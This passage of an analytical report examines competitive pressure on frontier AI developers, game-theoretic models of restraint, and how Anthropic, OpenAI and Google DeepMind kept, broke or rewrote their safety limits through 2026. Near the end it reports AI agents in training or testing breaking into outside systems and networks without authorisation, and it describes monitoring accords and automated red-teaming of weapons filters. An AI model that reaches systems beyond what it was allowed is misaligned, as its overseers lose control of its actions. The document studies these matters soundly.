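Still, companies can want agents and accept limits on them. Trading programs act too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but firms can restrict what the programs trade and how much. The online shop could let its agent edit test code at full speed while blocking it from deleting customer data. A limit on scope slows an agent only a little, so it may survive competition better than a rule that a person must approve every action. It also does less to keep people informed. Blocking deletions would prevent one kind of accident, but the shop's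 programmers could still forget how the payment code works.

### Selection without a decision

In the racing model and in Gwern's essay, somebody decides that restraint is too great a disadvantage. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, has made an evolutionary argument in which nobody has to decide this. Firms differ in how much they delegate to AI, and they tend to keep their habits or copy successful rivals. If firms that delegate more also grow faster, they will displace the rest.

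Suppose two groups of online shops each have half of a market. Shops in the first group require staff to approve their AI agents' decisions, and they grow by 5% a year. Shops in the second group have dropped this rule and grow by 10%. After 15 years the second group has two-thirds of the market, and after 30 years it has four-fifths. If it grew by 25% a year instead, it would reach two-thirds in about four years. The share of decisions that people approve falls even if every shop in the first group keeps the rule, because those shops make up a shrinking part of the market.

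The argument is weakest in assuming that firms that delegate more to AI agents grow faster. Agents make expensive mistakes, and a firm without people watching may take longer to notice them. Knight Capital, a trading firm that Gwern uses as an example, lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. But when such disasters are rare, competition is slow to weed out the firms that risk them. A firm with a 2% risk of ruin every year is still more likely than not to survive for 30 years, and until it fails, it looks better run than its cautious competitors. Competition also penalizes a firm only for harm to itself. If citizens lose influence over their government because thousands of firms and offices have automated, that loss doesn't reduce any single firm's profits.

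The argument is stronger for AI companies' customers than for the companies themselves. Customers such as online shops are numerous, so small differences in growth can add up without anyone noticing. There are only a few frontier developers, and what happens to them depends much more on particular decisions, investors and luck. But a developer can respond to the pressure on its customers by selling them the agents they would otherwise buy elsewhere.

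### A game with two developers

A simple game helps show what would have to change for developers to benefit from restraint. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a burdensome limit or race. The table shows what each gets.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

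Each number combines a company's profit with what it cares about in how AI turns out. If both developers restrain themselves, each gets 3, because they share the market and people stay in control. A developer that races alone gets 4, because it takes customers from its rival. The rival gets 0, because it loses those customers and still faces the danger it wanted to avoid. If both race, each gets 1, because they share the market but both face the danger.

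In a single round, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the whole industry.

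Now suppose that racing alone yields only 2, perhaps because some customers refuse to buy from a company that has dropped its limits. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than one half. A developer here doesn't need to sacrifice anything to restrain itself, but it needs enough confidence that its rival will do the same. Amodei's race to the top amounts to a claim that recruits, customers and the media can push the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3.

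Limits last for months or years, so developers also have time to respond to each other. In the first version, where racing alone yields 4, each developer could keep a conditional limit, restraining itself until it finds out that the other has broken the agreement and then racing permanently. Anthropic's 2026 change to its policy on pausing was a move towards this kind of conditional limit.

Two more numbers matter now. The discount factor *d* is the value of the next round compared with this one, so at *d* = 0.8 a payoff in the next round counts for 80% of the same payoff today. The number *k* is how many rounds pass before the other developer notices a breach. A developer that keeps the limit gets 3 in every round. One that breaks it gets 4 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which comes to a weighted average of 4 − 3*d*ᵏ. Keeping the limit is at least as good if

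*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3.

At *d* = 0.8, four rounds give 0.41 and five give 0.328, so the agreement holds if a breach is detected within four rounds. The limit would be ten rounds at *d* = 0.9 and one round at *d* = 0.5.

Some limits are therefore much easier to sustain than others. Rivals learn about the release of a forbidden model the same day, but outsiders might not find out for months if a company secretly used a new model to help build the next one during its waiting period. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei sees secret non-compliance as a risk in any agreement with authoritarian governments. Embedded evaluators would help by making *k* smaller.

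It may be harder to make developers patient. If a developer expects whichever company automates AI research first to win permanently, it doesn't expect many more rounds, so its *d* is low. If *d* is below one third, even the prospect of discovery after a single round won't deter it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that cooperation through repetition needs patient players, a game without an end and actions that everyone can observe, and that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. This seems too strong in general, because product releases are easy to observe, but it is more convincing for research inside a company.

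The game is too simple in several ways. In reality there are more than two developers, and each has less to lose from breaking an agreement if others are likely to break it too. The game's payoffs stay the same from round to round, but a real lead might become more valuable as AI improves, so a company that kept its word for three years could still break it in the fourth. The threat to race permanently is also dangerous, because a false alarm could end the agreement and punish everyone who wanted people to stay in control. Finally, the game leaves out the public's payoff. Two companies could keep their agreement perfectly even if it did little to prevent a gradual loss of control.

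### What could make restraint pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI companies face a collective action problem, a kind of problem people have sometimes solved. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the game. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other (a high *p*), gain a lot by cooperating (which raises the 3), lose little by cooperating alone (which raises the 0), gain little by breaking ranks (which lowers the 4), and all lose if nobody cooperates (which lowers the 1).

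Small changes in payoffs can matter. In the version where racing alone yields 2, raising the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 0.5 means that a developer needs to be only one-third confident, rather than one-half, that its rival will also show restraint. A government could raise this payoff by reserving some contracts for suppliers that keep certain limits, so that a careful company earns something whatever its rivals do.

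Customers and courts can change the payoffs too. A hospital may prefer an agent that asks before it alters a prescription. If courts make a developer pay when its agent destroys a customer's records, racing ahead while others hold back becomes less profitable. But customers can reward caution only if they can judge the product before something goes wrong, and they often can't. Boeing was under pressure to match a more fuel-efficient Airbus when it brought out the 737 Max without adequate testing or pilot training. Airlines and regulators turned against the aircraft only after two fatal crashes.

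Liability is also weak against a gradual loss of control. A crash or a deleted database has an identifiable victim, but if a ministry replaces its clerks with an agent that works as advertised, the ministry has no reason to complain and nobody has a reason to sue. Customers and courts can therefore do much more to support a rule against unapproved deletions than a limit on how much of the ministry's work AI takes over.

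### The developers' own testimony

In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks for preparation to coordinate, not for a slowdown now.

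Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. According to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 people had signed by 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,200. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of being able to pace development, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond.

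Several signatories described how competition affects their work. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that it feels as if competition forces all the laboratories to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen the pace of progress pressure laboratories to cut corners on safety, although he didn't think it was dangerously fast yet. His colleague Saul Reynolds-Haertle thought nobody could slow down unless everyone did.

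The signatories disagreed about nearly everything else, as The Decoder also reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because she considered the risks too serious for voluntary commitments alone. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start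 designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

These people are well placed to know how competition affects decisions inside their companies. Their account also suits their employers, since a company that can't stop alone has an excuse to carry on. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, didn't accept that excuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In the same article, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accuses technology companies of calling for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If competition were all that stopped a company from being more careful, it should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, though it might still object to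 a particular audit law for other reasons, such as cost or poor drafting.

### Executives who would not slow down

Other executives reject a slowdown altogether. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’* that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called it unrealistic and put the risk of extinction at "extremely small". Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of Cisco, expects any attempt to fail, according to Rediff's *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins* (2026). He wants companies to strengthen their defences at least as fast as AI advances. Both men sell security products, so they would gain from the policy they recommend. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, says in Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) that developers can add safety features to current systems without slowing down. This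 challenges the racing model's assumption that safety measures slow development. His claim is plausible for features such as a block on deleting data, but not for a waiting period, which requires delay.

Mike Cannon-Brookes, the head of the software company Atlassian, sees no immediate need for a pause. He also told reporters that rivalry between nations decides whether one happens, regardless of what anyone prefers, according to TechRadar's *‘It's out of our hands anyway’*. None of these men runs a frontier developer, so they are predicting what other companies will do.

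Governments also predict that their rivals won't pause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that America can't pause because China won't, and Axios adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that voluntary pauses by industry can't change a race that states are running for military advantage. In The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, calls development "paramount". Yet he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and other speakers at the forum where he spoke saw room for China and the US to cooperate on safety. The two countries could still agree on some specific limits, even if neither accepts a general slowdown.

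Predicting that nobody will hold back can help make it true. In the game where racing alone yields 2, a developer will race if it thinks its rival has a 40% chance of holding back, but not if it thinks the chance is 60%. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who signed the letter, expects coordination to be possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories all know that the others want to slow down too. He could be right if the real payoffs resemble those in this game. But if racing alone yields 4 and nobody can detect a breach in time, shared knowledge won't help, because each company would race even if it were certain the others had stopped.

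## Have developers kept the limits they announced?

Frontier developers have announced limits on themselves since 2023, so there is now a record to compare with the theory. A developer *keeps* a limit if it does what the rule requires for as long as the rule stands, *breaks* it if it doesn't, and *rewrites* it if it changes the rule. Developers are allowed to rewrite limits they set themselves, but a person who was counting on the old rule may end up no better protected than if the company had ignored it.

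Outsiders have proved few breaches. Breaches are hard to prove, and a company that sees one coming can usually rewrite the rule in time.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and can't do, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects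 came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

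On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images. That score is inflated because companies that make no such models got the points automatically, but the eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which would still have been the best result. Companies scored lowest, at 17%, on security for model weights, with eleven scoring zero. Every company published its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government.

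A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, signatories hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. A point, meanwhile, is only weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. Meta earned one on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some of the wording is so loose that careful readers could disagree about whether a company had, for instance, "empowered" its safety team.

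Public evidence also can't show which actions companies took because of the commitments and which they would have taken anyway. The six companies with the highest scores all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on this kind of work. Membership may help companies comply, or companies that were already careful may be more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, setting out what they did for each part and whether they changed their behaviour. The 2023 commitments included no such mechanism.

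The content of the commitments is a bigger problem for preventing a gradual loss of control than how often companies keep them. None of the eight requires a company to stop training a model, hold back a release or have a person approve any decision. A company could have scored 100% for compliance and still sold an agent that handles a ministry's casework without human supervision.

### Grades from an outside panel

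The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, one received a higher grade, four a lower one and three the same. On existential safety, the domain that includes provisions against loss of control, no company scored above a D+.

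These grades measure companies against the panel's standards, not their own promises, so a company that promised almost nothing could keep every promise and still fail. The panel's comments are more useful here. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain red lines, and called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

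The institute publishes the index partly to pressure companies through their reputations, so it isn't neutral. But anyone can check the claim against the companies' documents, and Anthropic has published an unusually full account of its changes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a unilateral limit that would apply if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

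After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have understated what the model could do. In one domain, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

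These were breaches, though minor ones that the company disclosed itself. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by loosening the rules. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That reason is believable, but loosening a rule can also bring a company into compliance without much change in what it does.

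Anthropic dropped another promise before fulfilling it. It had said it would define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would know what to look for next. It withdrew this commitment in March 2025, explaining in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. Two months later it activated its level-3 safeguards. It had presumably been developing the models they covered for some time, so the promise was probably due, or nearly due, when Anthropic dropped it. In February 2026, level 4 and everything above it were still largely undefined.

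In May 2025, the month its level-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the threats that its level-3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it broadened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general, arguing that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risks at that level.

Yet Anthropic did keep the main promise of level 3. It built filters that screen users' requests and its models' answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put them in place when it could no longer rule out the danger. In its assessment of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the rule gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards. The company is the only source for this, but the claim fits the theory of precommitment, and outsiders can at least see that the filters exist. Anthropic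 also says the burden was reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done if the burden had been severe.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company hopes to promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but it no longer commits to following them on its own.

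Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it originally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Carlsmith called this burning a lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must delay until it does at least as well. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but doesn't have to delay.

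Anthropic has no duty to wait in the hardest case, when a rival is close behind and careless. This is when the racing model predicts that developers will cut precautions. The duty also requires strong evidence, which narrows it further. If three competitors each independently have a 90% chance of having good safety measures, the chance that all three have them is only 73%, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

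### Why Anthropic changed it, and how critics answered

Anthropic's explanation is partly technical. It had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a capability threshold, and to be able to show governments and other companies that a danger had arrived. In biology, however, its models came to pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

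Anthropic also argues that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for any company to build alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable states isn't currently possible. Anthropic adds that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

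Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance would have been easy. The company deserves some credit for announcing its retreat instead, since looser definitions would have been harder to spot.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company to the mast. They had told the critic to hold Anthropic to it. The discussion also includes an acknowledgment that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

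Anthropic says in its defence that it hadn't yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went ahead. If so, it never carried on when the old policy required a pause, and it rewrote its promise rather than breaking it. But critics object that the company could release itself from the promise at all, because a binding limit should hold even when the company has a good reason to drop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. The company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object first.

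### Conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had already made its limits conditional. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

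OpenAI and Anthropic put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI's clause keeps safeguards in place until somebody shows that a rival has released something dangerous, and a release is public. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only once somebody shows that rivals are either far behind or suitably careful, and much of the evidence for that is private to those rivals. OpenAI's limit is firmer as written, although OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. However, the standard of being more protective than a reckless company is easy to meet, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's adjustment as a reason to relax as well.

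In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So by early 2026 all three of the highest-ranked companies had made important limits depend on what their rivals did. Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025, adding provisions for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down, and extending its safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

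### Revisions since then

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which had always been true and does not oblige it to do anything. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The change in July concerned the threshold for automated research, the one most closely tied to recursive self-improvement. If AI tools doubled the speed of AI research while a shortage of computing power and a lack of easy ideas halved it, overall progress would continue at its old pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect runaway improvement. That may be right, but people could hand over more and more of the research in this scenario without ever reaching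 the point where a safeguard is required.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Under the July wording, even a dramatic effect of this kind wouldn't be enough unless overall progress had also sped up.

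The main changes to Anthropic's policy since 2024 look like this:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months allowed between full evaluations, up from three | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's evaluations first | Looser |
| May 2025 | Level-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
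| February 2026 | Duty to delay depends on competitors | Looser |
| February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Faster research alone doesn't cross the threshold | Looser |

Over two years, Anthropic's policy has come to limit the company less and require it to explain itself more. Apart from the 2024 research threshold, the changes that made the policy stricter concern what Anthropic has to write down and show to others. The changes that loosened it mostly concern when Anthropic has to act and what its safeguards have to withstand.

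Anthropic has met at least some of the targets it set under the new system. One was to build an automated method of getting round its own weapons filters that was at least as effective as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. However, these targets are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own work on them. They also tend to be things a company with money and good engineers would want to do anyway, whereas keeping a promise to stop means giving up something the company wants.

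### Limits on military use

Military contracts put another kind of pressure on a developer's limits, because the customer is also the government. These contracts are also directly relevant to people's control of the state, since an autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who might have refused an order.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and that June it published AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The pledge had lasted for more than six years, so competition doesn't undo every limit quickly, but Google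 could still remove it just by revising its own published principles.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The limits that remained by 2026 applied to particular uses.

In February 2026 the US defence department insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up two of its remaining limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military suppliers. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at almost the same time and said that it, too, ruled out domestic mass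 surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

This is the clearest case of a developer keeping a limit despite serious consequences. It happened in the same week that Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, so a general tendency to give in to pressure doesn't explain both decisions. One difference may be that banning a use loses a company one customer's business, however large, while a pause affects everything the company sells. A ban is also easier to understand and defend in public. The Future of Life Institute's index still listed both of Anthropic's exclusions in July 2026.

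Keeping the limit did less to restrain the armed forces. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). With that many suppliers, the department can work around one company's terms. Anthropic's exclusion also doesn't cover systems that help people choose targets. The index's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. An officer who approves a target proposed by software is in the same position as the programmer who clicks "yes" without reading. Anthropic also justified the exclusion partly by saying that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons, a reason that could stop applying as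 models improve.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company promises to:

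1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

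The accord covers more of a company's internal governance than the 2023 commitments did. The earlier signatories promised to let outsiders attack their models, while the accord has an auditor examine whether the company's own controls work, including controls on models still in training. The board committee and the explicit reference to models breaking into other systems are also new. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently reported such break-ins in testing. The accord also includes xAI, which did not sign the 2023 commitments.

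In other ways, the accord requires less than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on what models can do, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and sharing information with the government. None of its four layers obliges a company to publish anything, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a study like Wang and colleagues' would have very little to score.

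Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies agree only to meet regularly and develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories do allow that it may make sense to turn these steps into law at some point, according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

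The most important gap is that no audit result obliges a company to stop. If an auditor finds that a developer can't reliably detect when its agents leave their test environment, the board committee has to make sure the problem is fixed, but the company can keep running the agents in the meantime. The accord also sets no limits on how much agents may do without approval or how far AI may build its successors. At least one signatory evidently wanted more. Two months later, Amodei called for mandatory testing, risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company, and measures against recursive self-improvement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

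### Learning or erosion?

Developers wrote their first safety frameworks before they knew much about their models, so some later changes were bound to be sensible. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff six months instead of three to evaluate a model properly because of something it had learned about evaluations. By contrast, a change made because rivals are moving fast isn't based on new evidence about the model's safety, and the danger that the old rule was meant to prevent is as large as before. Such a change may still reflect a lesson about politics, since Anthropic had hoped that governments would act and they mostly didn't.

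By that standard, the frameworks have become better methods of testing and reporting but weaker promises to stop. The promises are weaker even if Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is correct. In that case, a pause by one company would not have protected the public for long, and the original promise offered less protection than it seemed to.

The timing of the changes suggests that Anthropic may have loosened its limits to avoid being bound by them, but doesn't prove it. The company loosened its level-3 rules in the weeks around their activation. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its newest model didn't cross the threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A prudent company would do that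 if it saw that its rules wouldn't work, but a company that wanted to escape rules that would work would do the same.

Developers could provide better evidence by applying their old rules to new models. With each release, a developer could state whether its framework from two years earlier would have allowed the release and, if not, what it has learned since then that makes the release acceptable. Anthropic's risk reports could provide some of this evidence, because the company has promised to discuss in them where it falls short of its own recommendations for the industry. The case for learning gets stronger if those gaps close over successive reports, but if they widen and the releases continue, the company is not holding itself to what it once thought was necessary.

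Anthropic's delay of its next model in late 2026 is mixed evidence on whether a limit can make a developer do something it would rather not do. The company said that it acted proactively and that no incident had prompted the delay, so it seems to have shown more restraint than its weakened policy required. That counts against the view that it rewrote the policy simply to avoid ever slowing down. But a delay that depends on the judgement of the people in charge can end when their judgement changes, and neither rivals nor the public can plan around it.

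## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed part of their work in 2026, so theory and written policies can now be compared with real cases. Some of these slowdowns were reactive, coming after something had gone wrong, and others were preventive. The preventive ones are more relevant here, because a gradual loss of control may never cause an accident that prompts a developer to react.

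The reactive slowdowns followed incidents in which AI agents in training or testing reached outside systems or networks that nobody had authorised them to use. The main cases were these:

| Date (2026) | Developer | What stopped | How long | Trigger | Who verified it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | One stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Both: an incident, and signs of a dangerous capability | No public outside check | Anthropic paused some training too |
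| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Reactive: incidents in testing | No public outside check | OpenAI paused some training too |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Reactive: a new incident | Outside reviewers hadn't verified related fixes | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
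| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; a successor came about seven weeks later | Preventive: poor results in internal tests | No public outside check | Google released more models |
| November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Preventive | No public outside check | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | No end date reported | Preventive | No public outside check | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
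| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Preventive | No public outside check | OpenAI proposed shared standards |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It cited an incident in July and early evidence that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The second reason was preventive, since it concerned what Astra might be able to do.

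Much of OpenAI's research continued, including smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. OpenAI let other work resume case by case as each project met new security rules, moving safety research into the more secure environments first. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. The pause therefore slowed research but did not keep Astra off the market for long.

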